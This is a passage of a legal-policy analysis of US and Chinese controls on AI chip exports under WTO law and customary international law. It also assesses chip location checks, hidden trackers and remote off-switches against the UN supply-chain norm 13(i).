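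The norm provides weak political support for refusing some customers and almost none for the rule as a whole. It gives the rule's critics no stronger support, because refusing to sell a product doesn't involve tampering with it.

### China's draft controls

China published its own draft export controls on 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule. They covered 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

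China's draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. China would therefore control the transfer of a restricted model but let foreigners use it remotely. The United States, by contrast, has just begun to control remote use. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers.

Some duties apply before the draft becomes final. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the ministry is adding 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that requires registration before export. Registration lets the government see who is buying, but it is less burdensome than a licence, which the government may refuse.

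China demands that the United States justify its export controls, and it will have to justify these controls too, as it had to with its earlier export licences for gallium and germanium.

Trade law also covers the two countries' controls to different extents. The GATT covers trade in goods, which plainly include chips. But a trained model or a method for linking processors is usually technology, and an export restriction on technology alone falls largely outside Article XI. A complaint against the Chinese draft would have to rely on other WTO agreements or on China's own membership commitments, and would probably be harder to win.

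### Does the rule breach the GATT's ordinary obligations?

Article XI of the GATT bans export restrictions "made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures", but it does not cover duties or taxes.

In the 1980s Japan, under pressure from the United States, monitored the prices of its chip exports to discourage companies from selling too cheaply. A GATT panel found in 1988 that this system restricted exports, even though much of it consisted of official guidance rather than legal orders. The panel also found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were by themselves a restriction. The November rule would probably breach Article XI on the same reasoning, even if BIS eventually approved most applications.

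Article I requires a member that gives an advantage to goods destined for one country to give the same advantage to like goods destined for any other member. Britain and Malaysia are both WTO members, but chips can go to Britain without the new licence and cannot go to Malaysia without it. Any of the five countries would therefore have a fairly straightforward claim. The exemption for American-owned buyers is harder to attack under Article I, which covers discrimination by destination, not by owner.

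Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, is more cautious and calls both whether the controls breach the treaty and whether the defence succeeds "a surprisingly close call". In almost eighty years of security export controls, no GATT or WTO body has found that one violated the treaty's main obligations. In 1949 GATT members voted 17 to 1 to reject Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licences that discriminated against it. Jaffe finds the reasoning in the few cases thin and partly inconsistent. South Korea complained in 2019 about Japanese controls on chipmaking materials but withdrew the complaint in 2023, before any ruling.

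This history suggests that governments avoid the question rather than answer it. The 1949 members relied partly on the security exception, which they would have had little reason to do if the ordinary rules didn't cover export licences. A breach therefore looks more likely than Jaffe suggests, and most of the doubt is about whether the security exception would excuse it.

However, parts of the November rule do not fit Article XI well. The Article protects exports destined for another member's territory. If a Malaysian data centre rents computing power to a Chinese company, the chips are destined for Malaysia, so Malaysia is the natural country to complain about the lost shipment, and China has mainly lost a service. The rule also covers transfers within one foreign country, such as from one Malaysian company to another. Nothing is exported in that case, and the better objection is to the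 reach of American law.

### The security exception

Article XXI, the security exception, has three parts. Part (a) lets a member keep security information secret. Part (b) covers action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of three headings:

- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, the fuel of nuclear weapons
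- (ii) it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods carried on directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment
- (iii) the member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

Part (c) covers action under a member's UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security.

The leading decision on part (b) is *Russia–Transit*, from 2019. Russia had restricted goods travelling from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel could not review a security measure at all, and the United States, which took part as a third party, agreed. The panel held that it could, and then found for Russia. Its approach has three steps:

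1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the three headings applies. The words "it considers" do not cover this step.
2. The member chooses its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. It can't relabel a commercial interest as security. It has to explain the interest in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict.
3. The measure must be a plausible way to protect that interest. The panel asked only whether Russia's measures were so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe they were protective.

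The first step is the hardest for the United States. Heading (i) does not cover chips, because they are not nuclear fuel, even if a weapons laboratory could use them to simulate an explosion.

Heading (ii) fits best. The word "indirectly" helps the United States, because a Chinese cloud company may buy chips for commercial reasons and then supply the army. American officials say China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military makes such supply routine. But the heading applies to trade carried on *for the purpose of* supplying a military establishment. Most of the trade the rule covers has another purpose, and a possible military customer later in the supply chain is not obviously enough. A panel could find that the heading covers sales to companies with a record of military contracts but not the rest.

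Heading (iii) requires an emergency, which the *Russia–Transit* panel described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or heightened tension or crisis. Ordinary political and economic rivalry is not enough. In December 2022 another panel, in a case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, described an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. Tension over Taiwan is serious, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments were still describing agreements between their leaders. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the November rule departed from the "important consensus" of the two heads of state. The emergency need not be between the exporter and the country that complains, so if there were one with China, the lack of a crisis with Singapore would not matter.

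At the second step, China would quote what the 2018 Act says about preserving American leadership. It would also cite the January 2026 policy, under which the United States will allow H200 sales to China with a 25% tariff and a cap linked to domestic sales. China would argue that a tariff does not make a dangerous chip safe to export. The United States would answer that the same policy requires testing and customer checks, and that the most powerful chips remain restricted. A panel would probably accept that keeping computing power from a rival's armed forces is an essential security interest, even if the controls also serve a commercial one.

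The United States would have little trouble satisfying the third step. It would only have to show that its measure was not implausible, and would not need to show that a less restrictive rule would have failed. Renting chips is an obvious way around a ban on buying them, so a rule that restricts renting is a plausible response.

The defence is fairly strong for restrictions on sales to identifiable military buyers. It is uncertain for sales to commercial data centres, where it depends on how broadly a panel reads "indirectly" or "emergency".

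### Whether a voluntary norm could help the defence

The panel in *Russia–Transit* has already used a non-binding text in applying Article XXI(b). It noted that the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation in Ukraine as involving armed conflict, and treated this as evidence of an emergency. The resolution did not bind Russia, which had voted against it, but it was useful because it recorded what much of the world thought about the facts.

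Norm 13(i) could be evidence in the same way, but for a less important point. A government could cite it at the second step to show that all UN members share a security concern about the spread of malicious cyber tools, and that the concern is not a cover for protecting its own industry. The norm would not help at the first step, since it contains nothing about military supply or relations between particular states. It would also support only part of the justification, because the November rule's stated purposes go well beyond cyber operations.

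If a government says in the rule itself that it is applying a norm, that is some evidence of its motive. But a panel has good reason to discount a norm that the government's lawyers first cite after another country complains.

An entry in the Wassenaar list would be stronger evidence than norm 13(i), because members choose entries for their military importance. But other states can also use agreed lists against the exporter. In its WTO complaint, China said that the American control list has about 2,800 items while international instruments cover about 1,800, and presented the difference as a sign of excess. Going beyond an agreed list doesn't in itself make a control unlawful, but the exporter has to explain the extra items without being able to cite the other members' agreement.

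Part (c) is different, because it requires an *obligation* under the Charter, such as a Security Council arms embargo. A voluntary norm creates none.

The most promising argument under part (c) relies on a binding decision, Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep appropriate export controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution's definition of related materials includes equipment on national control lists that someone could use to design such weapons. An AI chip might qualify, and a state that refused one to a known nuclear weapons programme could reasonably cite the resolution. The resolution would not justify refusing chips for a car company's data centre. The Council required "appropriate" controls, which leaves states to decide what to license, and did not order them to deny a whole country computing power.

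### China's complaint and the American refusal of review

China requested consultations at the WTO on 12 December 2022, two months after the first controls, in the dispute known as DS615. The Office of the US Trade Representative represents the United States in the dispute. According to its *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China claimed breaches of GATT Articles I, X and XI. Article X covers how members publish and administer trade rules. China also relied on the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

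China has expanded the complaint in February 2023, September 2023 and January 2025. The last revision dealt with an American rule that is useful evidence of discrimination, because under it officials presume that they will approve licences for countries other than China.

Under WTO procedure, the two sides first consult, and if they can't agree, the complainant may ask for a panel, as Third World Network explained when China filed its complaint. China never asked for one. Jaffe wrote in April 2026 that the dispute had not gone to a panel, and USTR lists it as pending. The WTO has therefore neither condemned nor approved the chip controls.

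The United States holds that a panel would have nothing to decide. Pagán (2023), then the US ambassador to the WTO, wrote in a letter agreeing to let Taiwan join the consultations that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO members adopt an official interpretation to that effect. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reproduces the text. Under the proposal, each member would decide for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the headings applied, and a panel would only "note the invocation".

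Supporters of this view can cite the words "it considers" and argue that, in practice, no government will abandon a measure it thinks essential because three trade specialists disagree. The objection is that a member could then escape any obligation by saying the word "security", and that the three headings would have no function if the member alone decided whether they applied. The better reading of the text is that the member does not decide this alone. The American proposal for an official interpretation, which would need the votes of three-quarters of the members, may also suggest that the existing text does not settle the matter in Washington's favour.

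In December 2024 the Biden administration offered a compromise. A member hurt by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, arguing that it had lost an expected benefit even though nobody had broken a rule. The security measure would stay in place, but the member could receive compensation or withdraw some of its own concessions. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this. Such a remedy might be more useful to a country such as Malaysia than a ruling on the meaning of "emergency".

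China has not publicly explained why it has not asked for a panel, but it has several possible reasons. One is that a narrow interpretation of the exception would also limit China's own controls on critical minerals. Another is that a victory would achieve little, because a losing government can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, and the panel's report then stays without legal effect. The United States has blocked appointments to that body, and did so for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

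This happened to China in 2026. The South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) reports that on 30 January a panel ruled that American tax credits for clean energy discriminated against foreign goods, and rejected a defence based on public morals. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reports that the United States then appealed.

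China has also raised chip controls in the WTO's ordinary committees. In April 2023 it asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to disclose their reported agreement on chipmaking machines and submit it to WTO members for review. The American delegate replied that the Council for Trade in Goods was the wrong place to discuss national security (Kanth 2023, in *Trade*), but the United States has not named a suitable place within the WTO.

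### Economic coercion and the Nicaragua judgment

Chinese officials also make a broader accusation of coercion. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry used that phrase to describe the November rule, which it also called "long-arm jurisdiction". Customary law does prohibit some coercion. A state may not coerce another on matters that each is free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy.

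The ICJ considered how the non-intervention principle applies to trade in *Nicaragua v United States*. The United States had cut off aid to Nicaragua, reduced its sugar quota by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a complete trade embargo. The Court found that American support for armed rebels was unlawful intervention, but it did not regard the economic measures as a breach of the principle. If a total embargo during an armed campaign did not breach it, a licence requirement for one type of product is very unlikely to.

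The Court did, however, find the embargo unlawful because it undermined the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. The treaty had a security exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the judges reviewed whether the embargo was necessary and decided that it was not. They pointed out that the exception lacked the words "it considers necessary", which appear in GATT Article XXI. American lawyers can cite this contrast to argue that Article XXI is self-judging, but it supports them only on whether a measure is necessary, not on whether it falls under one of the article's three headings.

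The judgment is old, and some lawyers think that economic pressure can now be severe enough to count as intervention. The best case for that view would involve the third countries. In the November rule, BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists import restrictions and a worse export control status among the possible consequences. The United States is free not to sell a chip, but threatening to restrict Thailand's other exports unless it polices Chinese customers would pressure Thailand over how it governs its own territory. Even here, a complaint that the import restrictions broke the GATT would be easier to prove than a complaint of coercion.

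China has promised "countermeasures." If it means lawful retaliation, such as its own security controls, it needs no more justification than the United States does. But if China suspends its WTO obligations because it has decided that the United States broke its own, WTO rules require it to obtain a ruling first.

### Control over goods in other countries

International law allows a state to regulate conduct in its territory and by its nationals, and in some cases conduct abroad that threatens its security. It is much less clear that a state may regulate a foreign company abroad just because the company owns something designed with American software.

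At the WTO in 2023, China compared this rule to the United States forbidding a Chinese edition of a novel because its European author wrote it on an American computer. The comparison leaves out the military reason for the rule, but it fairly shows how little American content may be enough for American law to apply. American law normally exempts re-exports of foreign products that have only a small share of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption for the data-centre control.

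The European Community raised the same objection as China in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including goods made in Europe with American technology. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law let a state control them abroad in this way. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the American ban. The United States withdrew the measures that November.

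The American government can reasonably reply that it is holding foreign companies to re-export conditions they accepted when they bought American technology. It can also reply that it enforces the rules mostly at home, by refusing future sales or adding a company to the Entity List of restricted buyers. The consent argument is good for a data centre that signed such terms, but weak for a company that bought second-hand servers, or that leased out its chips lawfully before November and now needs a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

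China's own practice weakens its objection. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. It suspended the measure the following month during a trade truce. Now that two major powers have claimed control over exports of foreign-made products, it is harder to argue that customary international law forbids it, although each has protested the other's claim.

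Most of the objection that a control is extraterritorial disappears when the host government agrees to it. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines under Dutch law, and this is not generally considered extraterritorial. If Malaysia and the United States agreed on customer checks for Malaysian data centres, those checks would have a stronger legal basis than a rule BIS imposed there unilaterally.

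### Sovereign equality

The *Völkerrechtsblog* essay makes an objection that does not depend on trade law. Under Article 2 of the UN Charter, all states are sovereign equals, and the General Assembly proclaimed a right to development in a 1986 declaration. The essay argues that if one state decides how much computing power every other state may have, equality becomes a formality. It compares the chip tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

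States without nuclear weapons joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily and received promises on peaceful technology and disarmament in return, whereas the countries in the middle tier signed no agreement and received no promises.

The objection is weak as a legal claim. Sovereign equality gives states the same legal standing but doesn't entitle them to equal access to one another's products. Governments routinely treat other states unequally in visas, aid and arms sales, and Malaysia has the same right as the United States to refuse an export. The 1986 declaration is a recommendation, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

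BIS has repealed the tiers, but the November rule revives part of the problem on a smaller scale, since the United States again chose the countries by itself. At a minimum, the essay asks for public criteria, a hearing for the countries concerned and some form of review. BIS is taking comments until January 2027, so the five governments can be heard, but only after the rule took effect. BIS could meet much of the criticism, with little loss of security, by publishing the evidence of diversion and a way for a country to leave the list once it has dealt with the problem.

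Any of the five countries could file a WTO complaint against the chip rule, so the essay goes too far in saying that affected countries have no forum. Governments still use the system against the United States. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that members considered Brazil's request on 24 November 2026, though that dispute concerns tariffs, not chips. The United States would refuse review of a Brazilian complaint about chips, as it did with China's, but it would have a harder time claiming an emergency against a country that is not a military rival. That country's lost shipments would also clearly fall within Article XI.

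## How to judge tracking, remote disabling and bans on foreign chips

Norm 13(i), the UN supply-chain norm, applies more directly to tracking, remote disabling and bans on foreign chips than to export licences. A tracker or an off-switch is a function inside an ICT product, and a government that rejects foreign chips is judging suppliers. But the United States could cite the norm to defend tracking as a reasonable step to secure the supply chain, while China could cite it to object to the same tracker as a harmful hidden function.

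### Location checks by signal delay

One way to check a chip's location is to time how long a signal takes to reach it and return. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

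In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier might allow for 1,500 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, even that limit rules out mainland China, but not Singapore.

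A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot speed it up. Because a bad connection can also delay the reply, a slow one does not prove that anyone has moved the chip, and a government that treats a failed check as proof of smuggling will sometimes punish innocent customers.

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the location check can usually show only which country a chip is in. Supporters of mandatory checks mention a precision of about 50 miles (80 km), but the reply would then have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark would need to be close to the data centre. Someone who extracts a chip's secret identity key could also answer from another device near the landmark, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues want better physical protection for the key.

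Cost is not a serious obstacle to verifying where chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for several dozen landmark servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or at most about $12.5 million a year, which is still small compared with the value of the chips.

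### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act is a bill to detect chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. Its sponsors have revised it several times. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains a detailed version, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

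Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chips to a "destination of concern", such as a country under an American arms embargo. It could take several forms:

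- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another company the department trusts, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks by signal delay
- any other method that gives the department "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

The department could vary the requirement by region and company, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. It could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, provided the department met other conditions.

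The text excludes chips in the United States and products not designed or marketed for AI data centres. It also specifies that it does not direct the department to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

Supporters sometimes overstate this exclusion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page about an earlier version with similar wording, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But a law does not forbid something merely by not directing a department to do it, and Huizenga's text expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The department could not cite this law as an order to install kill switches, but the exclusion does not settle whether another law would let it do so.

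The bill was still not law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed a version in March, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill was expected to include it. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

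On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week. Lawmakers may have changed the June terms, so anyone who applies the norm to the final law should first check its provisions on kill switches and on the government's record of chip locations.

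### The H20 dispute

China was objecting to tracking within a few months of the bill's introduction. The dispute was about the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and the White House published an AI plan that called for exploring location verification.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The regulator's reasons, quoted by TRT World (2025), were that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Its stated aim was to protect Chinese users, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace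 watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). It repeated the denial in a blog post on 5 August. That month Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it. By November the Chinese government had issued guidance against using any foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres.

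The regulator's public reasons were fairly weak evidence about the H20. A bill that Congress has not passed shows what some lawmakers want in future chips, but it doesn't show what a company has already put in an existing one. The experts' reported claim about tracking has some basis, because engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, another chip from the same generation. The claim about remote shutdown has much less basis, since Ansari rates both built-in off-switches and remote disabling as still needing research and development.

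Nvidia's denial was not proof either, because a company with a secret backdoor would presumably also deny having one. A regulator may reasonably ask for documents and an independent inspection, and both requests would fit the 2021 guidance. China's regulator, however, relied on Chinese law rather than norm 13(i), so the summons shows how China handles this kind of suspicion but not how it interprets the norm.

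### Three designs compared with "harmful hidden functions"

On the most defensible reading of norm 13(i), a harmful hidden function is a secret function that could realistically cause harm. The norm does not mention consent, but asking who agreed to a function helps in judging whether it is secret, because people can only agree to something they know about.

**A disclosed location check.** Suppose a manufacturer documents the check, the owner installs the software, and their contract specifies who receives the results. The check is not hidden, and it reveals roughly where the chip is but nothing about the work it is doing. The main risk to the user is that the added software might contain a flaw. Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to study whether enhanced mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. A smuggler could lose a shipment because of the check, but the norm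 is meant to protect users' security, not their ability to evade the law.

The owner's consent may not mean much if every competitive chip comes with the same check. A second-hand buyer may not know about the check at all, so the seller should make sure later owners learn of it. With that precaution, a disclosed check is not a harmful hidden function.

**An undisclosed tracker** is hidden by definition, and nobody using the chip has agreed to it. The harm it could do depends on the user. Revealing that a shopping company's chip is in Malaysia does little damage, but revealing the exact site of a defence ministry's computers could help someone attack them. The tracker also needs a secret way to send data out, which an intruder might find and use. It therefore falls within the norm even if the government that ordered it only wanted to catch smugglers.

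Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers with AI chips where they considered the risk of diversion high. A device in the packaging is not a function of the product, though one hidden inside the server is closer to being one. An exporting government could defend a temporary device in a suspect's shipment as ordinary police work, but it would struggle to defend a secret tracker in every chip that way.

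**A remote off-switch.** In the designs Ansari describes, a chip needs a cryptographic licence that someone must keep renewing. If the licence lapses, the chip slows down or stops. One proposal would cut its performance to 1% of normal. An off-switch could do far more harm than a tracker to the owner and to anyone who depends on the owner's services, such as a hospital's patients.

A fully documented off-switch is not a hidden function, so a critic should rely on the norm's first sentence, which is about end users' confidence in a product's security. Few users would have much confidence in a chip that a foreign government could turn off. If the manufacturer disclosed that the switch existed but not who held the keys or when they would use them, that part of the function would still be hidden.

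| Design | Is it hidden? | What harm, and to whom? | Who consented? | Fit with norm 13(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed location check | No, if later owners also learn of it | Slight loss of privacy for the owner, and possible software flaws | The owner, though perhaps with little choice | Compatible if it is secure |
| Undisclosed tracker | Yes | It could expose sensitive sites and give intruders a way in | Nobody using the chip | A departure if the potential for harm is realistic |
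| Disclosed off-switch | No | It could stop the owner's work and services that others need | Perhaps the owner, but not necessarily the host country | Outside "hidden functions", but hard to reconcile with users' confidence |
| Secret off-switch | Yes | The same harm, with no chance to prepare for it | Nobody using the chip | A clear departure |

### The arguments over mandatory tracking

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that a location check is very different from a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the software would be transparent, could not switch off a chip and would not reveal what the chip was computing. It estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It argues that if exporters could show where their chips were, the United States could safely sell more of them to countries it now regards as smuggling risks.

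These are good reasons to think that a disclosed check is compatible with the norm. They are weaker reasons to think that the norm *supports* the check, because the check is mainly meant to enforce export controls, not to protect the chip's user. A government could add that the same signature helps a buyer confirm that a chip is genuine, which does serve the integrity of the supply chain, but the buyer could confirm this without anyone reporting the chip's location to Washington.

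The Action Fund also says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Huizenga's later text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of where each chip is and who is using it. A foreign ministry or research laboratory might mind the Department's record much more than one held by its supplier.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against kill switches mainly because a built-in control creates a single point of failure, so an attacker who defeats it could disable chips on a large scale. It compares the idea with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of 1993 that gave the government a way in and in which researchers soon found flaws. The objection is strong against off-switches, including disclosed ones, but much weaker against software that only reports a location.

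Nvidia accepted that "optional software features, controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors. The Action Fund quotes this sentence in support of location checks but leaves out the word "optional". A legally required check would not be optional, so Nvidia conceded less than the quotation suggests. But a mandatory check can still be open, and if it is, it is not a hidden function.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to avoid anything that makes foreign customers distrust its products. Its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written record of this and Nvidia did not comment, but his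 account fits the demonstrations on existing chips.

Effectiveness matters too, because it is part of the experts' standard for "reasonable" steps. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, points out that the bill allows "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits, so a data centre could hide evidence before auditors arrived. This fair criticism suggests that an exporting government should combine audits with another method.

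China's case is about control as well as secrecy. If American law lets officials demand tracking in exported chips, a Chinese buyer can reasonably worry about what else they might demand later, particularly because the bill does not prohibit off-switches. However, norm 13(i) gives more support to a complaint about a function that somebody has found than to a worry about what a future function might do. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing has also attacked the bills as a threat to those supply chains.

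### Open mechanisms under joint control

Petrie and colleagues have proposed a design that would answer some of these objections. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could prove facts about how the owner was using the chip, or enforce rules. The design would be open source, so that any government could inspect it. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules.

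Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore suggest that an international body agree on the design and oversee production. Inspectors would examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Each device could also contain a security processor from each of two rival blocs, and would lock down if the two processors disagreed.

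This would go further than the independent certification that the experts recommended in 2021, and it would largely answer the charge that a function is hidden. But it would not settle who may switch off a chip. If a majority of governments could change the rules, that majority could still use the rules against a country that had voted no. Petrie and colleagues accept that states might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty. They think early versions should verify facts and have no mechanism for forced updates.

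States would probably need a treaty to run such a system, and the treaty's terms would then matter more than norm 13(i). The technology is also years away. The parts of the proposal useful to a government judging a chip today are open documentation and inspection by a body that both sides trust.

### Remote disabling and sovereignty

A government whose data centres lose their chips to a foreign off-switch would probably rely on sovereignty as well as the norm, because only a breach of binding law would entitle it to take countermeasures. But states disagree about whether sovereignty in cyberspace is a rule that a state can break by itself:

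- **France** took a broad view in 2019. It said that a state breaches French sovereignty by producing effects on French territory by digital means.
- **Germany** also treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but said in 2021 that negligible physical effects and minor losses of function do not breach it.
- **The United Kingdom** does not accept a separate rule of this kind. In its view, a remote operation is illegal only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention.
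- **The United States** has said that a remote operation on a device in another country is not automatically illegal, although some operations without consent may be.
- **China** says that states must respect one another's sovereignty in cyberspace, including each state's authority over its own ICT infrastructure.

Suppose the American government ordered a manufacturer to disable 5,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre. On the French view, Malaysia would have a good claim. It would probably have one on the German view too, since losing the chips is more than a minor loss of function. On the British view, Malaysia would also have to show that the United States was trying to coerce it on a matter it was free to decide for itself. Trying to force a change in Malaysian foreign policy might meet that test, but trying to stop one smuggler probably would not.

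These positions are evidence of *opinio juris*, and a tribunal would notice the disagreement. They also limit what each government can credibly argue. France would struggle to defend a shutdown it had ordered, and the United Kingdom could not easily object to one on grounds of sovereignty alone.

It may also matter whether the chip stops because someone sends it a command or because its licence expires. Sending a command to a chip in Malaysia is an operation on a device in Malaysian territory. If the licence expires, the United States can say that it only declined to renew a permission, much as it might refuse to sell spare parts. Malaysia could reply that the United States had arranged in advance for the chip to fail on Malaysian territory, and that the effect is the same. Malaysia's argument seems slightly better if US law required the mechanism, but no international court has decided such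 a case.

Two other facts could change the answer. If the manufacturer disabled the chips on its own initiative, for example because the customer had stopped paying, this would not normally count as an act of the American government. If Malaysia had agreed to the mechanism beforehand, Malaysia could not complain when the United States used it as agreed. The data centre's consent would not be enough, because a private company cannot waive its country's rights.

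Ansari makes the related political objection that remote disabling would concentrate control over critical infrastructure in a few chip-producing states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI verification, works with its members' consent and cannot remotely shut down a reactor.

A disclosed location check raises fewer problems, because the chip keeps working and the owner knows about the check. The host country can still regulate it. Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department explain how its rules apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and offer flexibility where needed. American officials would need permission from both the host government and the owner to audit a data centre in person.

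### China's limits on foreign AI chips

Importing states can avoid a foreign off-switch by refusing to install foreign chips. In November 2025 China told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

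Tom's Hardware noted that the government had not published the directive. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force but describes it as reported, so the entry does not independently confirm the ban.

"Reasonable steps" can cover limits of this kind. The norm is meant to protect users, and here the state is protecting computers it has helped pay for. China could also say that it showed caution by limiting the rule to state-funded projects.

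The reported rule still fits the 2021 guidance poorly. The experts recommended transparent, objective and impartial ways of assessing risk, but China published no criteria. It had questioned Nvidia about one chip, yet the rule reportedly covers every foreign supplier, including AMD and Intel. The 30% completion limit makes sense as a way to avoid waste, which is part of being proportionate, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous a chip is, since a foreign chip is no safer in a data centre that is 40% complete than in one that is 20% complete.

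China also wants to develop its own chip industry, and a ban on all foreign products serves that aim whether or not the products are unsafe. At the UN in 2019, China said that security should not be a pretext for restricting market access. By that standard, it should explain why it could not test the chips or exclude only those it had reason to distrust.

Its treatment of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, was somewhat closer to the guidance. In May 2023 the internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator named the supplier, used a formal procedure and limited the ban to important systems. But it gave no technical details, so outsiders could not judge whether the risk was real.

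### The EU's approach to high-risk suppliers

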